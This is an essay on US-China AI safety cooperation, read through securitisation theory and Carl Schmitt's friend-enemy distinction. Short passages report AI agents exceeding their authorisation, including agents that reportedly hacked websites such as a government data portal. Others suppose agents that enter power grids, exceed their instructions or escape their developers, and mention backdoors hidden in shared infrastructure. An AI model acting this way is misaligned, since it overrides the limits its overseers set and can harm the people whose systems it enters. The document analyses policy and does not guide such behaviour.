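# AI Safety Cooperation Between Rival States as Security Politics

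## What rival states agree on in AI safety, and what makes a subject a security matter

AI safety cooperation is joint or reciprocal action by states to reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. Allies do much of it, but rivals also cooperate. In September 2026 the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, agreed to set up a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. Governments can treat such an agreement as ordinary policy, subject to normal debate, trade-offs and regulation. They can also treat it as a security matter, on the grounds that the survival of a nation, or of something else they value, is at stake.

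Each country's published text on the channel is a single sentence. The White House released its version late on 25 September, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, and the Chinese State Council followed the next day. The two versions, quoted together in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the American one refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI in general. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term, but *Urgent* (2026), the notice of the deal from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, used "AI".

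Neither sentence mentions national security. The term came up the week before, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism". The Associated Press report carried as ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) paraphrased him as saying it would cover AI incidents that could affect national security. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reported that China's Commerce Ministry had instead placed the new AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, with Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng in charge. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun presented the dialogue as a route to "global AI for good and for all", in a statement quoted in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Within nine days, officials had linked one modest diplomatic package to national security,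 trade and the good of humanity.

People rarely discuss agreements on aircraft safety or medicines in security terms. A faulty engine part or a contaminated batch of pills can kill people in another country, yet regulators handle these problems through certificates, inspections and recalls. It is not obvious why an AI incident should be different. Rivalry cannot fully explain the difference, because American and Chinese regulators also deal with each other over aircraft and medicines. Bessent even said that more openness between the two AI powers was important "just like any cross-border activity".

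A likelier explanation is that an AI incident can look like an attack to the country affected, though this is an inference that no official has offered. People seldom mistake a defective engine for an act of war, but it is much harder to tell whether an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks online by itself) found in another country's power grid was sent there deliberately. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

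### Kinds of AI safety cooperation between rivals

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, distinguish two kinds of cooperation. In coordination, parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals independently and in parallel. Their example is a declaration that 27 countries and the European Union signed in Seoul. In collaboration, parties work together on shared goals, as the American and British AI safety institutes did in a joint testing exercise, which is the paper's example. Rivals have tried or discussed both kinds, in four main forms.

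**Incident alerts** are messages in which one government tells another that something has gone wrong with an AI system. The September channel is the clearest example. Diplomats call this a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their forces. The published sentences do not define "incident". Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would handle communications on each side. Yeni Şafak reported that Bessent has said future talks could address autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

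**Exchange of testing methods.** Each side explains to the other how it checks its models for dangerous behaviour. Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries expected to "exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is coordination as defined above, because each country can keep testing its own models without opening them to the other.

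Most joint research happens in universities. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than those of any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent source of co-authors for Americans, though most American papers on the subject still have no foreign co-author. Governments have done far less together. As a precedent, Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods of nuclear verification. They think research into verification, or ways of checking whether a party is keeping its commitments, may also suit cooperation on AI.

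**Limits on military use.** In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later Bessent said that Trump and Xi had reached a broader understanding that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The two governments did not put this in any written statement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted. A written version would still need to define its terms. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants both countries to define "meaningful human control" together, because otherwise each could use the phrase to justify a different degree of machine autonomy (The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*).

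The September channel doesn't fit a simple division between military limits as security and everything else as ordinary policy. The head of a finance ministry proposed it, and the incidents it covers may well begin inside a private company.

### The vocabulary of securitisation

Securitisation is the process by which people come to accept a subject as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures. Ole Wæver, a Danish scholar of international relations, introduced the term in the 1990s. Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its best-known form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a familiar example that illustrates the theory's parts clearly.

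The **securitising actor** is whoever presents the subject as a matter of survival. In 2003 the main ones were President George W. Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair. The **threat** is the danger they name, which was above all Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. The **referent object** is whatever they say needs protection, here their own countries, allies and Iraq's neighbours. The **audience** is the people whose acceptance the actor needs. These were Congress for Bush and the House of Commons for Blair, and both voted for the use of force. **Extraordinary measures** are steps that normal politics would not allow, here a war that the United Nations Security Council had not expressly authorised.

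Until an audience accepts the claim, the actor has made only a securitising move. The move can fail, or it can succeed with one audience and fail with another. In a 2008 study of the British decision on Iraq, Paul Roe distinguished the moral support a public can give from the formal support a parliament can give. Blair had much more formal support than moral support.

These terms fit the September channel only in part, and this is again an inference, since none of the officials or reporters involved uses the theory. Bessent could count as a securitising actor, with the American nation as the referent object. But Bessent's reported remarks contain no claim that the nation's survival is at stake, and a telephone line between governments is hardly an extraordinary measure. American limits on selling advanced chips to China fit better, because Washington cites national security to stop trade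 that companies would otherwise be free to carry on. An official's use of the word "security" is therefore a reason to look for securitisation, but it is far from proof.

### Constructed framings and real dangers

Scholars who use this theory often call security threats "constructed". They mean that even a real danger becomes a security matter only when somebody says what it endangers and why normal procedures are not enough, and others agree. Newcomers tend to misread the term as "made up".

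Governments can therefore treat a subject as a security threat when the danger is absent, or leave it out of security politics when the danger is real. The claim that Iraq held stockpiles of banned weapons succeeded as a security framing, though inspectors found none after the invasion. Andrej Zwitter and Jaap de Wilde's *Prismatic Security* compares about 150,000 road deaths a year across 56 countries with an average of 5,312 deaths a year from terrorism worldwide between 1994 and 2004. Governments treat terrorism as a top security priority and leave road deaths to traffic law. They may be right to do so, since terrorists intend harm and could do more of it, but the comparison shows that the number of deaths alone does not predict which subjects become security matters.

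AI incidents are real events, whatever people call them. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI has acknowledged its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Given the known facts, officials could describe that intrusion as a computer crime, a defective product, a company's failure to supervise its own systems or a threat to the nation. Calling the last description "constructed" means that somebody chose it over the others. Whether they chose well is a separate question that depends a good deal on how dangerous the systems are.

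### Two possible threats in one agreement

An AI safety agreement between rival states involves two sources of danger: the AI system, which may malfunction or fall into the wrong hands, and the other state, which may exploit the agreement or may have caused an incident on purpose. How the parties frame the agreement depends on which danger they name. Much of the difficulty is that the same event can be attributed to either one.

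If officials name the AI agent in the power grid as the threat, both countries have the same problem. The referent object can be both populations, or humanity, and the sensible response is to share logs and technical details quickly. If officials instead name the other country as the threat, the referent object shrinks to one nation, and the same logs become intelligence that a hostile government could use. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, who wrote alongside Jiang, notes that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or be under someone else's control, leaving the country under attack struggling to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. According to the account in The Straits Times, the two governments might have only minutes to decide. An alert helps in that time only if the recipient is willing to believe the sender, and a government that has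 named the sender as the threat has little reason to.

States have some reason to fear a rival as a research partner. Bucknall and colleagues list ways in which cooperation on AI safety research could do harm, some of which require no bad intent. The work might advance AI capabilities in general, or help the rival more than oneself. Tests of whether a model can assist with biological or nuclear weapons draw on secrets that could leak. A partner who did mean harm could also hide a backdoor in jointly built infrastructure.

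Cold War negotiators sometimes managed to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons without strengthening their rival. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons, as Bucknall and colleagues recount. AI safety techniques cannot always be separated from capabilities in this way. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, makes models both better behaved and more capable. A country that shares such a method to reduce the danger from AI systems may also strengthen the rival it is worried about.

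Politicians in the United States and China have also treated warnings about AI as ploys to benefit the other side. Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" meant to give China an advantage, ChinaTechNews reported. The Chinese leadership and state-backed media called the warnings of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, "fearmongering" meant to give the United States an advantage. Both sides answered a claim about AI systems with a claim about their rival, without addressing how dangerous the systems are. Amodei himself treats both the technology and the rival state as threats. He holds that stricter regulation of frontier AI would require the United States and China to cooperate, and that China must not become the dominant AI power.

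## How a claim of threat changes the way a subject is governed

When an official says that an AI system or a rival government threatens the nation, the claim may change nothing, or it may move the subject into different offices and under different rules. One account of how this happens comes from Wæver, Buzan and de Wilde, known as the Copenhagen School after the city where their research group worked at a peace research institute. Its main rivals are a sociological account developed by the political scientist Thierry Balzacq and that of the Paris School, whose members look for security in the daily routines of officials.

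### The claim and the conditions that help it

Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) starts from an idea in the philosophy of language, that some sentences perform an action rather than describe something. A person who says "I promise" has made a promise. Wæver argues that the word "security" works in the same way. A state official who calls a development a security issue moves it into a special field and claims a right to use whatever means are necessary to block it.

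Not every mention of danger counts. The official has to present the danger as one that could end the state's existence as a sovereign unit, so that if the government fails here, no other question matters. Wæver takes this logic from Carl von Clausewitz's theory of war. In a war each side has reason to throw in all its forces, because the loser must submit to the winner's will. Politicians can apply the same reasoning to trade or technology without a soldier in sight. (Schmitt's thought also influenced the theory.)

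Wæver doubted that environmental damage belonged in the field of security. Pollution can be as serious as an invasion, but usually nobody intends it, and security has traditionally concerned one actor trying to impose its will on another. Wæver does not discuss AI, but by the same reasoning, a rival's hostile use of a model fits a security claim much better than a malfunctioning model does. A speaker who wants a security response therefore has a reason to emphasize the rival. An AI agent pursuing a goal that nobody gave it is harder to classify because it has something like a will but no state behind it.

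In their 1998 book, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde describe three conditions that make a claim of threat more likely to succeed, though a claim can meet all three and still fail. The first is that the speaker describes a mortal danger, a point of no return and a way out. The second is that the speaker holds a position of authority, such as defence minister. The third is that the danger resembles something people already fear, such as tanks at a border.

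### Acceptance and failure

In a 1995 essay, Wæver writes that, in principle, something is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so", which gives leaders most of the power. Three years later, Wæver and two co-authors wrote that an issue is securitised "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". In *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a 2016 review of the field, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka point out that the theory still contains both ideas and that they are in tension. If the audience decides, a leader's declaration is only a proposal and cannot make something a security problem by itself.

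Wæver's own example of failure comes from the communist governments of Eastern Europe. For decades they met demands for change by invoking security. In a crisis the ruling party would sacrifice its old leader, and a new one would win back the elite by calling for the restoration of order. In 1989 nobody at the top wanted to make that call. Poor economies and a lack of legitimacy were old problems, so Wæver attributes the failure to a new one, which was that the elites had stopped supporting their own order. A leader who invokes security raises the stakes and, if the attempt fails, may end up weaker than if they had kept quiet.

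Under the 1998 definition, a claim of threat succeeds if it wins enough support for leaders to be able to justify emergency steps, even if the government takes none.

Many claims of threat move a subject up the ordinary political agenda without suspending the rules. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde noticed that claims about environmental security mostly had this effect, which they called "politicization only". If a senator calls AI incidents a threat to national survival and gets hearings and a research budget in return, the senator has succeeded politically but has not securitised the subject.

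The weak point of this theory is the audience. Critics complain that the Copenhagen School never said who belongs to it or how to tell when it has accepted a claim, and Wæver concedes that the term needs a better definition. Balzacq and colleagues review several proposed solutions. In a study of trafficking in Central Asia, Jackson proposes treating a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, but it is unclear how much change would be enough. Salter divides the audience into popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations. The most usable suggestion is to look for the "enabling audience", the people whose agreement empowers the government to act, such as the House of Commons for Blair.

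Even the enabling audience, the people who must agree to a measure, is hard to observe in diplomacy. Two governments can often set up an alert channel without a vote in any legislature, so this audience may be a dozen ministers and officials. Outsiders may wait decades to read what they said.

### The measures, and what counts as extraordinary

Extraordinary measures are often easy to recognise in domestic politics because they break a written standard, as when a government detains people without trial. In foreign policy, the standard for what counts as ordinary is vague. Diplomats routinely negotiate in secret, and a government can usually leave an informal arrangement without anyone's approval. Secrecy around a diplomatic channel on AI is therefore weak evidence of securitisation.

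Members of the Copenhagen School admitted that they found it difficult to describe international environmental regimes, the agreements and bodies through which states handle shared problems, as securitisation at all. Other scholars doubt that securitisation should be identified by exceptional measures. Basaran, whose work Balzacq and colleagues discuss, examined the waiting zones that states create inside airports and found that they often rely on ordinary laws. Trombetta argues that people who call the environment a security issue often do so to give it priority rather than to seek emergency powers.

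Comparison with another subject makes it easier to judge whether a measure is extraordinary. One can check whether the same two governments use the measure for a similar subject that nobody describes in terms of survival. For AI incidents, aircraft safety is a reasonable choice. If aviation regulators share their findings openly while the AI channel sends everything to a classified system, a claim of threat may well explain the difference. However, AI incidents may also involve more sensitive information for ordinary reasons, so the comparison is only as good as the subject chosen.

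Most writers regard the measures as a loss for democracy because they shift power towards political executives and security agencies. The measures need not always have this effect. *Transformative securitization*, an article on how Denmark and Norway responded to COVID-19, the Russian invasion of Ukraine and climate change, finds that some responses strengthened the executive and narrowed debate, while others, especially on climate, drew more people into the debate.

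### Context and routine

In the Copenhagen account, a successful claim changes the situation in which people hear it. Balzacq thinks the situation also shapes what a speaker can plausibly say, who counts as credible and how listeners take the words. It includes immediate circumstances, such as whether the speaker is addressing a summit or a committee hearing, and broader ones, such as a country's institutions and its memory of past attacks. On this view, a securitising actor has to win over a particular audience with metaphors, analogies, images and emotions that it already understands, and a speech that persuades one parliament may sound absurd in another. Wæver accepts that arguments lose their force in other times and places. Critics reply that this is hard to reconcile with the idea that the word "security" has a power of its own.

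Circumstances can also prevent a claim of threat from being accepted. *Variations of riskification* (Barquet, Morsut and colleagues, 2024), a study of how four European cities adapt to climate change, lists three obstacles that the same group identified in earlier research. Where several ministries or tiers of government share responsibility for a subject, they may not all accept the same claim. A society that has learned to tolerate a danger may refuse to see it as existential. Established industries may resist a description that would reduce their control. All three obstacles plausibly exist for AI in the United States, where private companies build the systems and several departments have an interest in them.

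The Paris School, whose best-known members include Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, puts less weight on speeches. Its members study police officers, border guards and intelligence officers, and the databases, profiles and risk assessments they use. These professionals can turn a subject into a security matter by handling it with their usual tools. According to Bigo, this is how European security agencies led officials to handle migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking as one continuous security problem. Balzacq also studied the European Union's information exchange systems, and finds that linking databases helped turn some of their users into security professionals.

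Researchers using the three accounts would look for different evidence. If an AI alert line moved from a trade ministry to a military command, a follower of the Copenhagen School would look for the speech that justified the move and for signs that the necessary people accepted it. Someone using Balzacq's approach would also ask what had happened in the weeks before, who was listening and why they trusted the speaker. A Paris School researcher would examine the duty rosters, reporting forms and access lists, and might find that military staff had been running the line for a year before anyone gave a speech.

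These choices affect whether scholars find that an issue has been securitised. Most scholars who have studied European migration policy conclude that governments securitised migration. Boswell disagrees, because politicians made few public attempts to link migration with terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Where officials did connect the two in practice, they mostly used migration controls to catch terrorists and seldom used counter-terrorism techniques to control migration. Balzacq and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how much weight each scholar gives to words and to practice. The Paris approach has the advantage of not depending on a vague concept of audience. Its weakness is that security staff do a lot of routine administrative work, and a researcher who counts all of it as securitisation will find securitisation everywhere.

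Critics such as Wilkinson question whether the theory applies outside Europe's democracies, arguing that it implicitly assumes free speech. Hansen's example is honour killings in Pakistan, where a woman in danger may increase the danger by speaking about it. The criticism is only partly fair to Wæver, who developed the theory by studying Cold War détente, in which Western governments tried to persuade communist ones to stop treating contact with the West as a security threat. It is a stronger criticism of the audience requirement, because citizens who cannot safely object may stay silent even when they disagree.

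Vuori, who wanted to test securitization theory in as many political systems as possible, concluded that security claims serve different functions in different places but always have to do with protecting legitimacy. Ciută and Wilkinson dispute that these claims follow a single logic. Either way, for any agreement that includes China, a researcher would do better to look for acceptance of a security claim among party leaders and ministries than among the public, and would usually have to infer it from what those leaders and ministries do next.

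### Threats, risks and ordinary policy

Officials can also describe a subject as a risk, a way of talking about danger that does not fit very comfortably into either security or ordinary policy.

*Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012) distinguishes threats, which cause harm directly, from risks, which lie in the conditions that make harm possible. If an AI agent gets into a power grid, the threat is the agent or whoever sent it, while the risk lies in outdated software, missing activity logs and the grid's dependence on one supplier.

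Each description calls for a different response. People defend themselves against a threat, which may require urgent and exceptional steps. They manage a risk by making what they value less vulnerable, whether or not an attacker ever appears. *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance* (Morsut and Engen, 2023) quotes Corry's description of the usual result as "programmes for permanent changes aimed at reducing vulnerability". Ordinary policy needs no special claim about danger. Barquet and colleagues give the example of education policy, where officials pursue goals particular to the subject that have little to do with state security.

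Mees and Surian (2023), in *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens*, show how researchers can tell these framings apart in policy documents. They analysed 19 Dutch documents and interviewed seven policymakers and experts. The signs of a risk framing were words such as "probability", "resilience" and "precaution", responsibility given to risk scientists and insurers, and the use of risk models. The signs of a threat framing were words such as "urgent", "survival" and "emergency", responsibility given to soldiers and police, and the use of military surveillance and civil defence budgets.

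One study found that the Dutch government treated flooding as a risk but did not treat heat or drought in the same way, although climate change contributes to all three. Flooding had decades of institutions behind it, including its own law, its own commissioner and a fund of about €1.25 billion a year. The finding supports Balzacq's point about circumstances and is a reason not to ask whether a government has securitised "AI" as a whole. The same government could treat AI-enabled intrusions as threats, model failures as risks and faulty customer-service software as a consumer problem.

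Scholars disagree about whether risk framing is a mild form of securitisation. Corry says it is separate, with its own advantages and dangers. Barquet and colleagues place it on a scale between ordinary policy and classical securitisation. Morsut and Engen use lockdowns and compulsory masks during the COVID-19 pandemic to illustrate risk framing, because authorities explained the measures openly and the public saw them as legitimate. But a follower of the Copenhagen School could just as well call a lockdown an extraordinary measure that an audience had accepted. Corry's separation is more useful for the agreements discussed here because it distinguishes telling officials to stop an enemy from telling them to fix a weakness.

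Risk framing can be hard to notice. In *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2024) found that officials in Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands presented risk-oriented securitisation as "business as usual". This middle way can also do harm. Barquet and colleagues found that specialists in Dordrecht, Halmstad, Stavanger and Bergen handled climate risks as technical matters with little urgency, which took wider social questions out of politics and may have held back more ambitious plans. A government that hands AI incidents to risk specialists may avoid a quarrel with its rival but also forgo public debate about which dangers are acceptable.

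### One agreement in three versions

Suppose two rival states agree to alert each other when an AI agent causes serious damage across a border. The three invented clauses below create the same basic duty, though real texts usually mix their language.

As ordinary policy: *The parties' regulators shall report serious failures of AI products to each other within 72 hours, on a common form, and shall review the form every year.*

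As risk: *Because failures of AI agents are uncertain and may spread, the parties shall exchange data on incidents and near misses in order to find and reduce the weaknesses that make such harm possible.*

As threat: *To protect the nation against AI-enabled attack, each party shall immediately notify the other, by secure line, of any incident that could resemble one. Neither party need disclose information that would endanger its security.*

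The likely consequences follow from the theory and the Dutch list of actors and tools, but nobody has tested them on a real AI agreement.

| | Ordinary policy | Risk framing | Threat framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible office | Product or industry regulator | Risk agency or testing institute | Defence, intelligence or leader's office |
| Secrecy | Trade secrets only; summaries public | Experts share data; public sees totals | Classified by default |
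| Room for compromise | Wide: deadlines, forms and costs | Moderate: thresholds and methods | Narrow: concessions look like exposure |

The regulator can give way on the deadline in return for a shorter form, and nobody will accuse it of betraying the country. The risk agency can also bargain over how serious a near miss has to be before anyone must report it. But it will find it harder to agree to less monitoring, because an uncertain danger always gives someone a reason to keep watching.

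The defence official has the hardest job, because the details that make an alert useful are also intelligence for the other side. Even agreeing to report within the hour could reveal how quickly the country detects intrusions. The official is likely to protect the exemption at the end of the clause and offer little else. Threat framing has some benefits. It can get a head of government on the telephone in the middle of the night, which few product regulators could do, and it suits an incident that really is an attack.

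A text's framing does not determine how people will use it. If the parties sign the regulatory version but send every form through an intelligence agency, a Paris School researcher would ignore the calm wording and study who handles the forms.

### A test for any agreement

An introductory chapter from E-International Relations suggests first asking who is being secured, from what and by whom. The questions below add what is needed to tell whether a claim of threat has succeeded or has only been made.

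1. Did somebody with authority claim that a nation, humanity or something else of great value might not survive? Write down the speaker, the threat and the referent object. If the speaker talked about probabilities and vulnerabilities, the framing is risk.
2. Whose agreement did the government need before it could act, and did those people agree? Look for a vote, a signature, a budget or an order. Applause is weaker evidence.
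3. Did the claim let the government do something it does not do for a comparable subject with the same country? Choose the comparison before looking at the answer.
4. Would the government have done it anyway? A measure that officials had drafted before the claim, for commercial reasons, says little about the claim's effect.
5. Whatever the speeches said, who runs the agreement from day to day, and with what forms, databases and clearances?

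If only the first answer is yes, a securitising move has taken place. The move succeeded by the Copenhagen School's standard if the necessary audience also accepted the claim firmly enough for leaders to justify extraordinary measures, even if the government has not yet taken any. The third and fourth questions show whether the claim changed how the government handles the subject. If the first answer is no for an agreement but the fifth shows that security professionals control it, the Paris School would call the subject securitised and the Copenhagen School would not. A careful reader should report the two results separately.

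## The friend–enemy distinction and agreements between enemies

An official who claims that a nation's survival is at stake often names an enemy as well as a danger. Carl Schmitt (1888–1985), a German legal theorist, held that politics rests on telling friends from enemies. His writings do not imply that enemies cannot cooperate, so an AI safety agreement between the United States and China could be genuine even if the two are enemies. But they do give reasons to expect agreements between enemies to be narrow and full of exceptions.

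### What makes someone an enemy

In *The Concept of the Political* (first published in 1927, expanded in 1932), Schmitt looked for a test of what counts as political. He wrote that moral judgements ultimately distinguish good from evil, aesthetic ones beautiful from ugly, economic ones profitable from unprofitable, and political ones friend from enemy. He meant the friend–enemy distinction as a criterion and did not claim that it described everything politicians do.

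Schmitt's enemy is a public one. Latin calls the enemy a people fights *hostis* and a person one dislikes *inimicus*, and Schmitt meant only the first. People don't have to hate a public enemy or think him wicked, and doing business with him can even be profitable.

Schmitt distinguished an enemy from a competitor or debating opponent by "the real possibility of physical killing". War has to remain possible, though it need not be frequent or desirable, and avoiding it may be sensible. No nation is another's enemy forever, and a state can stay neutral. A religious, moral or economic quarrel becomes political when it grows strong enough to divide people into groups that would fight each other. The needs of the conflict then come before the original motives. A government that has reached this point with China would judge a chip sale by its effect on Chinese power and give little weight to the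 seller's profit.

Schmitt held that the state decides who the enemy is, because it can order its citizens to kill and to risk death. He argued that no general rule or neutral third party can settle this, since only the people involved can judge whether an opponent threatens their way of life. He also thought a people that lets others choose its enemies is no longer politically free.

This part of the argument relies on a comparison with self-defence that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* finds misleading. A person under attack already has a life to defend, but a political community can end while all its members survive, and it partly decides what it stands for and who belongs to it by choosing an enemy. Leaders who name an enemy therefore help define the community as well as report a danger. The philosopher Leo Strauss complained that Schmitt wavers between treating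 enmity as a fact about politics and treating it as something people ought to preserve, a criticism the American political writer Damon Linker has recently recalled.

### Schmitt's Nazi record

Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933, though he had earlier argued against letting it take power legally, and became known as the regime's "Crown Jurist". He defended Hitler's killing of political opponents without trial and worked to purge German legal scholarship of Jewish influence. He also wrote a learned defence of the Nuremberg race laws, which his present-day admirers regret as "opportunism", according to The American Interest (2005). Academic competitors who thought him a careerist helped push him from his position of influence in 1936. He then turned to international law, at first apparently to justify German expansion. The Allies detained him after the war as a possible defendant at Nuremberg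 but did not try him. He never repented or held another academic post.

Scholars disagree about how far this record discredits the theory. Some see an ambitious man whose earlier work is separate from his later conduct. Others point to his antisemitism and to continuities between his earlier and later work. *The Concept of the Political* gives them some support, because Schmitt wrote there that a state in a critical situation must also decide who its enemies at home are. A reader can use his account to understand how governments come to treat each other as enemies without accepting that they should, but Schmitt himself used it to support a dictatorship.

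### Appeals to humanity

Schmitt argued that humanity cannot wage war because it has no enemy, "at least not on this planet". An enemy is still a human being, so the word "humanity" cannot distinguish one side from the other. A state that fights in humanity's name is fighting its own war and has claimed a universal word for itself. Schmitt wrote that "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat", adapting a line from the French anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon.

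He thought this made wars crueller. A state can drive an ordinary enemy back behind its borders and then make peace, but an outlaw from humanity seems to deserve destruction. The international lawyer Martti Koskenniemi (2006) describes how readers applied this argument to the war on terrorism, in which the United States held 660 prisoners from Afghanistan at Guantánamo Bay. On this reading, the United States treated them as enemies of humanity and so denied them the status of legitimate opponents.

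Leaders also speak for humanity when they talk about AI. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Xi, in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, called AI "a trusted tool for humanity" and said that it must always stay under human control. A follower of Schmitt would ask which government gains from such language, who would write the rules, and whose companies would have to slow down. Schmitt similarly asked who would hold the "frightening power" that any worldwide economic and technical organisation implied.

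Schmitt's suspicion of appeals to humanity is fair, but it proves less than he thought, because an appeal can serve one country's interests and also be correct. If somebody used an AI model to make a dangerous pathogen, people in every country could die, including those whose governments had dismissed the warning as a trick. An appeal is also harder to use against a rival that has made it too and signed the same text. Presenting humanity itself as under threat, which scholars call macrosecuritisation, can therefore help two enemies agree, although one can also use it against the other.

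### Schmitt and securitisation theory

In a 2003 article, "Words, Images, Enemies", the international relations scholar Michael C. Williams argued that securitisation theory resembles Schmitt's idea of politics because it has roots there. Schmitt thought that any disagreement could become political if it was intense enough. Wæver and his colleagues think that any subject can become a security matter if people accept it as a threat to survival. In both accounts, the crucial moment comes when leaders claim that normal rules no longer apply.

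If he is right, the theory may have inherited Schmitt's faults. A leader who can turn something into a security matter just by saying so closely resembles Schmitt's sovereign, who alone decides whether an emergency exists. Defenders reply that a security claim needs an audience, which can ask for reasons, dispute the evidence and refuse. Williams himself developed this answer, arguing that having to justify a claim to others opens it to criticism that Schmitt's theory of decision leaves no room for. Wæver also generally prefers to return subjects to ordinary politics. Schmitt, by contrast, feared that life without enemies would be shallow.

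The reply is sound, but the difference is smaller than it first appears, because Schmitt's sovereign needs supporters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a ruler can hardly suspend the law without the backing of a large and powerful enough part of society. Schmitt gives these supporters no claim to hear good reasons, however, so the quality of the debate matters a great deal, and it varies with the measure. American legislators and companies argue in public about chip exports to China, but the few officials who approve an incident channel can accept a claim about the enemy that no outsider has a chance to question.

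Another difference, especially important for AI, is that Schmitt's enemy has to be a group of people who could fight, while securitisation theory also allows floods, diseases and malfunctioning machines to count as threats. An AI agent that had escaped its developers might endanger millions of people and still not be an enemy by Schmitt's definition. Taken literally, his theory would class an agreement to stop such agents with the technical regulation of traffic, which he considered no more political than the tie between passengers on the same bus. The agreement would become political if one government suspected the other of having sent the agent. These conclusions are inferred from Schmitt's definitions, since he died in 1985 and never considered the case.

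### Whether enemies can make agreements

Schmitt's definition does not rule out agreements between enemies. He allowed for trade with an enemy and for a policy of avoiding war. Behnke's *‘Postmodernising’ Security* (2015) goes further and argues that peaceful negotiations between states depend on a prior agreement about who is friend and who is enemy. On this reading, calling another state an enemy means recognising it as an equal, and therefore as a state one can deal with. A state that wants to convert or destroy its opponent has much less to negotiate about.

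In *The Nomos of the Earth* (1950), Schmitt argued that enemies once had such an arrangement. From the rise of the modern state until the First World War, European governments accepted that each had the right to go to war. Because they did not have to settle who was in the right, they could make peace without assigning blame, and other states could stay neutral. They could also agree on how to fight and, in Schmitt's telling, usually spared civilians and their property. *The Friend and the Enemy* (2025), an article on the religious side of Schmitt's thought, likens this kind of war to a duel between legitimate opponents.

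Schmitt's historical account is selective. Europeans applied these rules among themselves but seldom extended them to the peoples they colonised. Schmitt also had a motive for admiring a world divided into separate territories without outside interference, since he used the same principle during the war to defend Germany's domination of Europe. The weaker claim, that enemies can limit how they fight while remaining enemies, does not depend on his account.

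Schmitt later distinguished enemies by how far their conflict can be contained. A conventional enemy fights within accepted rules. A real enemy will settle for a division of territory, perhaps after a war. An absolute enemy allows no such settlement, and Schmitt blamed absolute enmity on powers that believed their values applied everywhere. The Cold War fits this theory poorly, because the United States and the Soviet Union both had universal ideologies, yet they set up a hotline in 1963 and limited their nuclear arsenals from 1972. A shared fear of nuclear war, rather than agreement on borders, seems to have made this cooperation possible.

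AI makes Schmitt's preferred remedy harder to use, because an AI agent can enter a power grid without a soldier crossing a border. Rules about targets may be more practical. Xiao suggests that the two governments identify protected categories of critical infrastructure and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI. Like the rules that protect civilians in war, such lists put certain things off limits, and a government can follow them without trusting the other side's intentions.

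In the Kellogg Pact of 1928, governments renounced war as an instrument of national policy, but with reservations for self-defence and other purposes. Schmitt argued that these exceptions determined what the treaty meant in doubtful cases, because each state decided for itself when one applied. An AI alert agreement that let governments withhold information that might endanger their security would have the same problem, because each government would decide for itself what it had to disclose about a serious incident.

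Schmitt probably overstated the problem. The 1972 arms control agreement led the two superpowers to create a joint commission where they could raise doubts about compliance, and a 1987 treaty let each send inspectors to the other's missile sites. Neither arrangement relied on a neutral judge, much as Schmitt would have predicted, but both made it harder for either side to interpret its promises entirely as it liked.

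### Adversaries, rivals and friends

The word "enemy" covers many kinds of relationship, which later writers have tried to distinguish. In *The Challenge of Carl Schmitt*, the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe (1999) wrote that Schmitt's disturbing questions remain relevant in a world that only seems to be at peace. She accepts that politics always involves an "us" and a "them" but denies that the two sides must be prepared to kill each other. In later work she distinguishes enemies, whom one wants to destroy, from adversaries, whose ideas one fights while accepting their right to defend those ideas. She sees the aim of democratic politics as turning enemies into adversaries.

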